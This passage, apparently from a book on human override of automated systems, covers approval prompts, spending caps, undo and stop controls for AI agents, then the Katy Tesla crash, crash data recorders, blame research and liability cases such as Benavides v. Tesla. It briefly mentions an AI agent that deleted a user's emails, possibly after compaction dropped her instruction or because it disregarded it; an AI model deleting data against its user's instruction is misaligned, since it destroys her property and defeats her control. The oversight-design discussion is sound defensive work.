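Prompting the user only before irreversible actions would remove most prompts. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions are irreversible, though a model classified the actions and nearly half were in software engineering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that deleting files, sending emails and making purchases always warrant approval, while reading files generally doesn't. This is too lenient about reading, because an agent that has read private messages can repeat them later, and the people who wrote them never agreed to that. The guide also usefully recommends more scrutiny when an action affects other people, costs a lot or is new to the agent. A designer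 could add a limit on quantity, so that the agent has to ask before it changes, for example, more than 20 emails at once.

A spending cap limits the loss even if the user never looks at an approval prompt. With a cap of $50 a day, she can't lose more than $350 in a week, even if every mistaken purchase is legally binding. A cap that is too low blocks purchases she wants, such as a flight, while a higher one lets more small mistakes through. The payment service should enforce the cap, because the model can lose track of one written only in the chat.

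Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Delayed email sending works the same way. In the earlier inequality, a delay increases H, the time available for an override. Thirty seconds is enough for someone watching the screen but not for someone at dinner, and an hour would make the agent useless for urgent messages. The delay could depend on the recipient, with none for a colleague the user writes to daily and a longer one for a stranger.

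Undo lets the user act after seeing the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people care about being able to undo an action and to work out afterwards what happened. An agent therefore needs to record what it changed and keep the old version, which takes storage and leaves copies of things the user may have wanted deleted. Many small actions can also be hard to reverse, even if each one is reversible. Restoring hundreds of emails one at a time could take an evening, so the undo button should reverse the whole task.

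A stop control that works from any device has to reach the software that runs the agent without passing through the model. That software should refuse new actions at once, cancel any that are waiting, and show the user what the agent has already done. If the agent runs on a computer at home, the phone needs a connection to that computer, which also has to be secured and can fail. As a backup, the user should be able to cut off the agent's access through the email or bank account itself.

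Stopping halfway can also cause problems, for example when the agent has booked the flights but not the hotel. An agent's stop button should leave undo working, unlike the 737 MAX cut-out switches. To test the button, a designer can fill a dummy inbox until compaction occurs, start a bulk deletion, press stop on a phone, and count how many more emails the agent deletes.

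## Establishing who was in control after an accident

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver, who was delivering food, had only minor injuries. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), he told investigators that the car had been in its self-driving mode and that he had "passed out". Within days, Tesla said the driver had overridden the system by flooring the accelerator.

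The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, supports part of each account. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes but leaves the driver fully responsible. He then "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed. Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* and Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* describe the sequence in the court records:

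1. Near a stop sign, the driver pressed the accelerator and the car went through the intersection.
2. The car signalled left for the next delivery and began to steer left.
3. The driver pressed the accelerator again. The steering wheel turned right, and the car headed for the cul-de-sac where the woman lived.
4. Within about six seconds the pedal was fully down and the car had reached 73 mph.
5. The driver did not brake at any point in the final minute.

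### What "overrode" can mean

People who say that the driver overrode the system may mean that his foot moved a pedal, that he decided to take control, or that he caused the crash, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The car's data are good evidence of the pedal's position, but the word "overrode" is still ambiguous. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) cites evidence from an earlier trial that pressing the accelerator with Autopilot on overrides only the speed control, while Autosteer, automatic emergency braking and collision warnings stay on. The article is not certain that Full Self-Driving responds the same way. Electrek, a news site that is often critical of Tesla, says Full Self-Driving does keep steering. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reported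 that the acceleration disabled the system, but the NTSB's text doesn't make that claim.

Whether the driver decided to take control is much harder to establish. The published evidence leaves four explanations to compare.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| He pressed the pedal on purpose | Searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid", and the earlier press at the stop sign | Impatience explains a brief push better than 73 mph towards a house |
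| He meant to brake and hit the wrong pedal | Drivers who often nudge the car forward may keep a foot over the accelerator | No published evidence shows that he was trying to brake |
| He lost consciousness | His own account | Tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack, though a faint can leave no trace |
| The car accelerated by itself | The family's lawsuit raises the possibility | Investigators found no mechanical fault, and the data show a pressed pedal |

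A Tesla executive wrote in a post quoted by Transport Topics (2026) that the accelerator stayed down even after the crash. He offered this as evidence against the driver, but it fits panic or unconsciousness at least as well as a deliberate decision.

The distinction matters for the criminal case because Texas prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. Under Texas law, that means recklessly causing a death, and a reckless person is aware of a serious risk and consciously disregards it. Someone who floors the accelerator while trying to stop produces the same pedal data without consciously disregarding a risk. The phone searches matter to the prosecution because they bear on what he intended. They are limited evidence, though, because they date from May and many owners complain about a slow car without ever driving it recklessly.

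The NTSB has not determined the cause of the crash and wrote that all aspects of it remained under investigation. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* nevertheless reported that the agency blamed the driver and not the software, and AP wrote that the agency's findings suggested the software was not at fault. A crash can also have several causes, as the NTSB found in Mountain View. In Katy, investigators could still ask whether supervising the system had gotten the driver into the habit of keeping a foot on the accelerator, and whether a car with speed limit data should have accelerated in response to a full press there.

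### The state of the Katy case

When the preliminary report came out, the driver was in jail with bail set at $150,000, and the court had scheduled his next hearing for 10 August, according to the local news site Covering Katy. If a jury convicts him, he faces two to 20 years in prison. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, is investigating the crash separately.

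The dead woman's daughter and son-in-law sued Tesla and the driver four days after the crash. Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026) reports that they allege negligence, defective design and a failure to warn. They claim that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated unintentionally. They filed the complaint before the NTSB's report came out, and their lawyers have since said they want to analyse the car's data themselves. The suit can succeed against Tesla even if the driver is guilty, since one party's fault doesn't rule out another's.

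An earlier Texas crash is a reason to wait for the full investigation before deciding who was in control. In April 2021 a Tesla Model S hit a tree near Spring and burned, killing both men in it. A local constable was "100% certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat, but according to CleanTechnica (2021), Tesla already knew of evidence that somebody was. The NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause from its preliminary report. In 2023 it attributed the crash to speeding by a driver impaired by alcohol and sedating antihistamines. The driver had died and could not correct the constable, a common difficulty when the user is also the victim.

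### What vehicles record and who can read it

An event data recorder (EDR) is a memory, usually in the airbag computer, that saves the last few seconds of data when it detects a crash. The longstanding US standard requires only five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second of speed, accelerator and brake. It doesn't require the EDR to record whether a driver-assistance system was on. A five-second record of the Katy crash would probably have started after the car abandoned its left turn, so it would have shown a man flooring the accelerator but not what the software had been doing beforehand. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the standard to 20 seconds and ten readings a second for future cars.

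The UN rules for event data recorders, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require a recorder to log a sensor's failure if that is why a reading is missing. Otherwise an investigator might mistake a missing brake reading for evidence that nobody braked.

A 2015 US law makes EDR data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent, a court order or the authority of a federal safety investigation to access the data. The EU keeps the data anonymous and lets national authorities use them only for accident research and analysis, so European investigators need other evidence to assign blame to a particular driver.

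Manufacturers often hold much more data than the EDR records. The Katy driver agreed to let investigators download his car's data, which included camera footage, speed logs and pedal positions. Tesla cars also send crash data to the company, so an executive could describe the driver's inputs three days after the crash. The manufacturer decides what these logs contain, how long they are kept and what each field means.

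The recorder that UN Regulation 157 requires in automated cars is separate from the EDR and shows who was driving. Its name is the data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. It stores a time and a reason for each of these events, among others:

- The system switches on or off, with separate codes for a driver who uses the off switch, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator.
- The system asks the driver to take over, with the reason for asking.
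- The system weakens or blocks something the driver did.
- The system starts an emergency manoeuvre or a minimum risk manoeuvre.

The recorder has to survive a serious crash, resist tampering, and let investigators read its data through a standard connection. The *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum for vehicle rules, also recommends storing continuous data around a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information.

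The aims of these rules gradually became more modest. A presentation by Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, described data that could establish "the cause of any crash" along with the status of the system and the driver. According to UNECE, the working party later agreed that the main purposes were to monitor safety and to identify when the system was in control. It accepted that courts might use the data to decide liability but did not make that a goal. The narrower aim is sensible, because an investigator could learn from the recorder that the Katy driver overrode the system with the accelerator, but not why his foot was on it.

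Regulation 157 didn't apply to his car, which needed supervision, and the United States doesn't require an equivalent recorder.

### Why US crash reports look back 30 seconds

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires makers to report certain crashes within five days of learning about them. For supervised systems like Full Self-Driving, these are crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or set off an airbag. The maker has to report such a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engaging it, even if the attempt failed.

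The window prevents a maker from excluding a crash because the system was off at the moment of impact. In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency or roadwork vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact. If only the final instant counted, these would have been crashes under human control, although the driver had almost no time to act. Braking hard at the last moment also switches the system off, so without the window, a crash that the driver tried to prevent this way would be left out of the statistics.

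The choice of window changes the answer, as some hypothetical crashes illustrate. Tesla uses five seconds in its own safety statistics.

| What happened | On at impact | On in the last 5 seconds | On in the last 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system gave up 0.8 seconds before impact | No | Yes | Yes |
| The driver switched it off 12 seconds before impact | No | No | Yes |
| The driver switched it off 40 seconds before impact | No | No | No |

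NHTSA's published reasons for collecting the reports don't explain why it chose 30 seconds. The figure fits the takeover studies, since it is longer than even the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took to resume control, though shorter than Merat and colleagues' drivers needed to steer steadily again. But the window also includes drivers who switched the system off properly and then crashed for unrelated reasons. That is acceptable for the rule's purpose, since NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) describes the reports as a way to identify potential defects and decide which crashes to follow up. "Engaged" in this database means that a crash is worth a closer look, not that the software was driving at impact or was at fault.

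The public often can't examine a crash closely enough to establish who was in control. On 30 September 2026 a Tesla Model X left a road in Naples, Florida, and hit a traffic-light pole, killing a passenger. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* (2026), which relies on Electrek's reporting, says that Tesla marked the system as "Verified Engaged". Tesla withheld the three items that NHTSA lets makers claim as confidential: its description of the crash, the software version, and whether the road met the system's operating conditions. An outsider would need all three to judge whether the driver could have intervened.

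The database also depends on which crashes manufacturers learn about and how they classify the systems involved. A company whose cars send it crash data learns of more crashes than one that waits for complaints, so its cars can look more dangerous just because it is better informed. NHTSA says some companies have reported supervised systems as automated ones, or automated systems as supervised, and that it is working with them to correct these errors.

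### Questions to ask in order

An investigator would do better to begin with the information the machine gave the user, because that determines which actions were reasonable. An investigator who starts with what the user did will tend to find that the user did something wrong.

1. *Which mode did the machine display?* This may differ from the mode it was in. If the Katy car still displayed active steering after the driver pressed the accelerator, he had some reason to think it would make the turn.
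2. *What warning did it give, and when?* The answer helps determine how much time the user had to override the machine. A warning half a second before impact may satisfy a checklist, but it gives the user no chance to respond.
3. *What did the user do?* Pedal and steering data show movements. Footage from a camera facing the driver, if the car saved any, would be better evidence of whether he was awake.
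4. *Did the machine yield?* In Katy it yielded control of the speed, while control of the steering is still unclear. MCAS yielded to the thumb switches, but not for long.
5. *Are the data complete, and can anyone check them without the maker?* An investigator should look for gaps, then compare the log with evidence that the maker doesn't control, such as security cameras, phone records and marks on the road.

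The NTSB's confirmation of Tesla's account was only partly independent, although Covering Katy described it as independent. A security camera outside the car recorded its path, but the pedal reading came from the car's own electronics. If the car's sensor or software had misreported the pedal, Tesla and the NTSB would have read the same wrong number. Investigators therefore also need to check the pedal hardware. In this case, according to the court records, they found no sign that the pedal had stuck.

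Tesla is a formal party to the NTSB investigation. The agency routinely gives manufacturers this status because it needs their help to interpret the data, and in return they agree not to publish findings early. In April 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the Mountain View investigation after the company published details about the crash and blamed the driver. A manufacturer has an interest in a finding of user error, just as a surviving driver has an interest in blaming the machine. If the driver dies, only the manufacturer is left to give its side. In the Benavides case in Florida, missing crash data became a separate dispute.

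The same questions apply to AI agents. Summer Yue believes that compaction removed her instruction before her agent started deleting emails. A log of the agent's commands can't confirm this, because it would look the same if the model had the instruction and disregarded it. The software would also have to save the text in the model's context window at each step.

### Moral crumple zones

Even complete data can lead to an unfair verdict if people expect too much of the human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation, despite having only limited control over what happened.

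One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the machinery had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments suggested that the system contained too much water, so the operators cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. This made the accident worse, but it was a reasonable response to what the panel displayed.

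Her other main case is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode without the hard limit that normally prevents a stall. One pilot held the nose up for much of the next four minutes, and the aircraft stalled. At very low measured speeds the computers rejected the readings and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the speed rose and the warning started again.

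Accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, which were real. Elish objects that automation had left the pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, then gave them control at the most difficult moment. They were also victims of the crash people blamed them for. The same is true of the 737 MAX pilots whom some investigators criticised.

The case of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, came closer to a criminal verdict on who was in control. In March 2018 the car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The NTSB listed her inattention first in its probable cause, and criticised Uber's weak safety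 culture and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The term "moral crumple zone" could excuse people who behaved badly, so it should not be applied to every operator who gets blamed. Sterz and colleagues' three conditions for responsibility (power, knowledge and self-control) can help test whether it fits. The Three Mile Island operators lacked knowledge. The Tempe safety driver's job was to watch the road, and she could have looked up. She probably met all three conditions to some degree and so deserved some blame, but that doesn't explain why she was the only defendant. If the Katy driver floored the accelerator on purpose, the term does not apply to him.

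### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested whether people divide blame evenly between a human and a machine. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver took over and hit the pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both made mistakes.

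Participants mostly blamed the driver who made a mistake, whether human or machine, but when both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Both made mistakes in many crashes with supervised systems, including Mountain View, where the software steered wrongly and the driver didn't correct it. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with makers in such cases, and suggest that legislators should set the safety standards instead. But their participants judged short written stories, while a jury hears weeks of evidence about the machine's design.

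In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2022), participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, yet still put most of the blame on the driver. Giving people better information about takeover times may therefore not be enough to make their judgments fairer.

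The pattern changes when the user has no driving to do. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), Pöllänen, Read, Lane and colleagues asked 396 people who was to blame when cars hit pedestrians. When the car was fully autonomous, participants put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. A manufacturer may therefore attract less blame if it keeps the user formally in charge than if it automates all the driving. That would give it a reason to offer an override whether or not anyone can use it.

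Other experiments found people harsher towards machines. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, even in situations that are harder for a machine. This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because it compares separate cars rather than two drivers sharing one. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) is harder to reconcile with that result, because it found that people judged the automation more severely even when it worked together with a human. Blame probably depends heavily on how the story divides the work, so Awad and colleagues' finding doesn't show that machines generally escape blame.

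The Awad and Pöllänen studies described crashes that killed pedestrians, so their results don't show how people judge a driver who is also the victim. An older simulator experiment comes somewhat closer, because participants judged a crash that had happened to them. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley had participants ride in a simulated car and then experience a crash that another driver had clearly caused. Participants blamed their own car more if it had been driving itself than if they had been driving. Giving the self-driving car a name and a voice reduced the blame. However, nobody was hurt, and the participants had made no mistake of their own.

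When a real accident kills the driver, two influences on blame probably oppose each other. Sympathy may make people reluctant to blame the driver. But people can also see the death as a risk the driver chose to take, and there is no other victim to prompt harder questions about the manufacturer. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the mistakes of driver and machine the same and changing only whether the driver or a pedestrian dies.

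## Dividing liability when the user could have intervened

An investigator can stop after reporting that the machine steered wrongly and the driver failed to correct it. A court hearing a claim for damages also has to decide how much of the damages to attribute to each failure. If the driver was hurt, her part in causing the crash reduces her own compensation. Compensation for a pedestrian hurt in the same crash is not reduced, because the pedestrian did nothing wrong.

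### Comparative fault

Comparative fault is a legal rule that divides a loss according to each party's share of the fault. American states differ on what happens when the injured person's own share is large. Under pure comparative fault, which California uses, people recover whatever part of the loss others are responsible for, even if they were mostly to blame. Most states bar compensation if the injured person's share is above 50%, and some of these also bar it at exactly 50%. A few, including Alabama and Virginia, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which almost any fault that helped cause one's own injury defeats the claim. These rules can differ for claims about defective products.

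Suppose a self-steering car leaves the road and injures its driver, causing her a loss of $1,000,000. The jury finds her 67% at fault for not correcting the steering and the maker 33% at fault for the defective design. The last row of the table shows what she recovers from the maker, and the other rows show what she would recover if her share of the fault were smaller.

| Driver's share of the fault | Pure comparative fault | Barred at 50% or more | Barred above 50% | Contributory negligence |
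|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 | Nothing |
| 50% | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 67% | $330,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The cut-offs mean that a small difference in blame can be worth a lot of money. In a state that bars claims by drivers who are more than 50% at fault, a maker facing $1 million in damages saves $510,000 if it persuades the jury to put the driver's share at 51% instead of 49%. An obvious way to do this is to point to a control that the driver could have used.

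Suppose the crash injures a pedestrian instead, with the same loss and the same split of fault between driver and maker. In some states each defendant pays only its own share, so the pedestrian can claim $330,000 from the maker and $670,000 from the driver. If the driver has $50,000 of insurance and no savings, the pedestrian ends up with $380,000. Other states let the pedestrian collect the full $1 million from the maker, which can then try to recover $670,000 from the driver.

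The injured driver can't recover her 67% share of the loss from anyone, because she would have to sue herself. Her liability insurance doesn't help, since it covers harm she does to other people. Unless she has health or accident insurance, she bears that share alone.

### The crash at Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best-known case in which a jury divided fault between a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was talking on his phone and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's speed. He dropped the phone and felt around for it with one hand. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025), the car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Independent's *Judge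 orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* puts its speed at about 62 mph. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who went to trial against Tesla alone. They said that the car had inadequate warnings and that three features were missing from its design, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists:

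- Geofencing, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.
- A camera to check whether the driver was watching the road.
- Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's own lane.

Florida has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The maker can be liable under either test without having been careless, and the user's carelessness alone does not excuse it.

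### The disputed data

Much of the trial concerned data from McGee's car. IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash* tells the story largely as the plaintiffs did. In its account, Tesla said it couldn't recover certain Autopilot data, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the data with a hacker's help, and the data showed that the car had detected the hazard seconds before impact but hadn't braked.

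Tesla (2025) gives a different account in its post-verdict motion. The company says that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that the relevant data still existed, and that the court found no bad faith on its part. It accepts that the car detected the parked Tahoe, but says the detection happened in "shadow mode", which collects data for developing future features and can't brake or steer.

The two accounts disagree more about Tesla's conduct than about what the car recorded. The data show that the sensors detected the Tahoe, but not that a car would be safer if it braked for every object beside the road, since false alarms could cause rear-end collisions. Tesla argues that this risk was why carmakers in 2019 limited automatic braking to vehicles ahead in the same lane.

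The judge decided the handling of the data had no bearing on punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. But she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew of the defects. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, later said on a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was guessing at the jurors' reasons, but if she is right, they awarded most of the money for something that happened after the crash.

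### How the $243 million adds up

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Tesla owes only its share of that sum, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay for its own percentage of the fault.

| | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.10 million |
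| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | $242.57 million |

The compensatory figures in The Independent, $19.5 million and $23.1 million, are what remains after the reduction, so multiplying them by 33% again would be a mistake. Some early reports of the verdict gave a total of $329 million, which mistakenly adds the $200 million to the full $129 million rather than to the reduced amount.

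The punitive damages fall on Tesla alone and account for more than four fifths of the $243 million total. The $42.57 million is therefore a better measure than the total of what a jury makes a manufacturer pay for its share of the blame for an accident.

If McGee had suffered Angulo's injuries, he would have recovered $23.1 million of the $70 million under the same percentages, because Florida still used pure comparative fault in 2019. In March 2023 the state began barring people who are more than 50% at fault for their own harm from recovering damages, including in product cases. Under the new rule, McGee would get nothing from Tesla for those injuries, while Angulo would still get $23.1 million.

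### Tesla's case against the verdict

Tesla says McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and the facts make that a serious argument. He drove the road every week and admitted that the car had only ever stopped at that sign because he braked. He knew that controlling the car was his job. In the 75 seconds before the crash, the car sounded one alert telling him to put his hands on the wheel and displayed four visual warnings, including one that cruise control would not brake because his foot was on the accelerator.

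Tesla also argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. According to its motion, more than 70 models then had driver-assistance systems, but only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, used geofencing, and only four used a camera to watch the driver. Under Florida law, juries must judge a design by the state of the art when the maker built the product, so it matters little that a feature became common later. Tesla adds that if makers have to pay whenever a reckless driver misuses a safety feature, they will be tempted to leave the feature out.

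Some of this evidence also helps the plaintiffs. Tesla stresses that the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the final 20 seconds, but he was groping for a phone at the time. The plaintiffs complained that the monitoring system couldn't distinguish touching the wheel from paying attention. The car had also locked him out of Autopilot before for keeping his hands off the wheel, which shows that he knew the rules but also that the car had a record of him breaking them.

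The industry comparison isn't decisive either. One car had geofencing and four had cameras, so the technology existed, but that doesn't mean every car needed it. A camera that caught McGee looking down might have changed nothing, since he had just ignored several warnings. A jury could reasonably have put his share higher than 67%, but it could have found him the only cause only if it believed that none of the missing features had a realistic chance of helping.

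The claim about innovation is hard to assess because neither side offers measurements of how liability affects new safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers has told the appeal court that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). These lawyers earn their living from liability claims, and the business groups on Tesla's side represent companies that have to pay them.

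### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she found ample evidence for it and no new arguments in Tesla's request. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

The attorneys general of those three states support Tesla and want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had enough evidence to find that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November,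 Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The driver's share of the fault also matters to the punitive damages. The cap that the states mention would be $387 million if it were three times the full $129 million, and the award would fit under it. Tesla says the calculation should start from its own $42.57 million share, which would make the cap $127.71 million. It also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of compensation it owes.

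| If the appeal court | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the verdict alone | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Limits them to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| Removes them | $42.57m | Nothing | $42.57m |
| Finds Tesla not liable | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial or reduce the compensation itself.

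The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues against any punitive damages. It points out that the plaintiffs went to trial only on strict-liability claims, which don't require proof that Tesla was at fault, whereas punitive damages require very serious fault. It also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in 2025. Jeremy Banner died when his Model 3, on Autopilot, drove under a truck trailer. The court was deciding before trial whether his family could ask for punitive damages, and it left their claim for compensation in place. If Tesla won only on this point, it would still have to pay for a third of the harm.

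### When the driver is the victim

Drivers and their families have done less well in court. The Independent says that earlier suits over Tesla's self-driving features ended without a trial, except for two that Tesla won before California juries in 2023.

Justine Hsu's Model S hit a kerb on a Los Angeles street in 2019 while Autopilot was on, and she said the airbag broke her jaw. Tesla answered that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets. In April 2023 the jury awarded her nothing. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had warned drivers clearly enough and that Hsu had been distracted.

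Micah Lee died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. His two passengers, including an eight-year-old boy, suffered serious injuries. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it wasn't clear Autopilot was on. In October 2023 a jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

Two other families settled with Tesla on confidential terms. The relatives of Walter Huang, the driver killed at Mountain View, settled in April 2024, just before the trial was due to start. The family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez settled in September 2026, less than two months before their trial. He died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck blocking a California motorway with its lights flashing. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*, Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes and he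 had generally kept contact with the wheel. The judge had let the family pursue a misrepresentation claim, calling the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading".

These cases don't show that juries are more likely to hold a maker liable when the victim was a bystander than when the victim was driving. The Lee passengers had no control over the car, and they also lost. The two California juries rejected the claims against Tesla outright, so they never divided the fault, and the rule that reduces an injured driver's compensation did not affect the result. The evidence also differed. McGee's car was certainly on Autopilot, for example, and the Miami jury heard about the missing data.

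Settlements distort the comparison further. A company has the most reason to settle the claims it expects to lose, so the cases that reach a jury aren't a random sample. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot suits after the Miami verdict, and nobody outside the negotiations knows whether injured drivers were paid less than injured bystanders.

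The Mendoza case could have provided a much better comparison, because the driver's brother was in the passenger seat and survived with serious injuries. Suppose a jury had heard claims for both brothers, put each loss at $1,000,000, and found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. The driver's family would have recovered $330,000. California makes a defendant who is partly at fault liable for all of an innocent victim's economic loss, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only for its own share of pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the passenger's loss was economic, he could have collected that plus 33% of the remaining $400,000 from Tesla. His total of $732,000 would have been more than twice what the driver's family recovered for an equal loss.

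### German and British law on automated cars

Germany and Britain have written rules for cars that, unlike McGee's, let the user stop supervising. The two countries expect different things of her.

Since 2017, section 1a of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required that the driver be able to override or switch off the automated system at any time, and that the system prompt her to take over with enough time to do so. It also states that a person who switches the system on and uses it remains the driver, even while the car is driving itself. Section 1b lets her turn her attention away from the traffic, but she has to stay alert enough to take over without delay. She must take over when the system prompts her, and also without a prompt when it should be obvious from the circumstances that the system can no longer cope, for example because the car keeps braking hard for no reason.

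An injured pedestrian in Germany can claim from the car's keeper, normally its owner, without proving fault. The keeper's compulsory insurance pays, and for automated driving the law doubles the limit for deaths and injuries to €10 million per accident. But this strict liability doesn't cover someone who was helping to operate the vehicle when she was hurt. Under section 1a the user is still the driver, so an injured user probably can't use this route. She would then have to prove that the car was defective or that someone was at fault, although a court might still decide that a user who was reading a newspaper wasn't helping to operate the car.

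Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats the person in the driving seat as a "user-in-charge" while an authorised system is driving, and prosecutors can't charge her with an offence for the way the car drives. She is still responsible for matters such as insurance and whether children are wearing seat belts. If the car alerts her to take over and she hasn't done so by the end of the transition period, she becomes responsible for the driving again.

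Under the British act, then, a user-in-charge can ignore trouble that the car hasn't warned her about, while a German driver can't if the trouble is obvious. The British rule fits the evidence on takeover times better, because it doesn't expect someone who was allowed to look away to notice danger without a warning. But a user-in-charge who sees a hazard and does nothing keeps her immunity, while one who takes the wheel becomes the driver and can be prosecuted for how she drives. Courts should allow for how little time she had, or the law will discourage overrides that might save someone.

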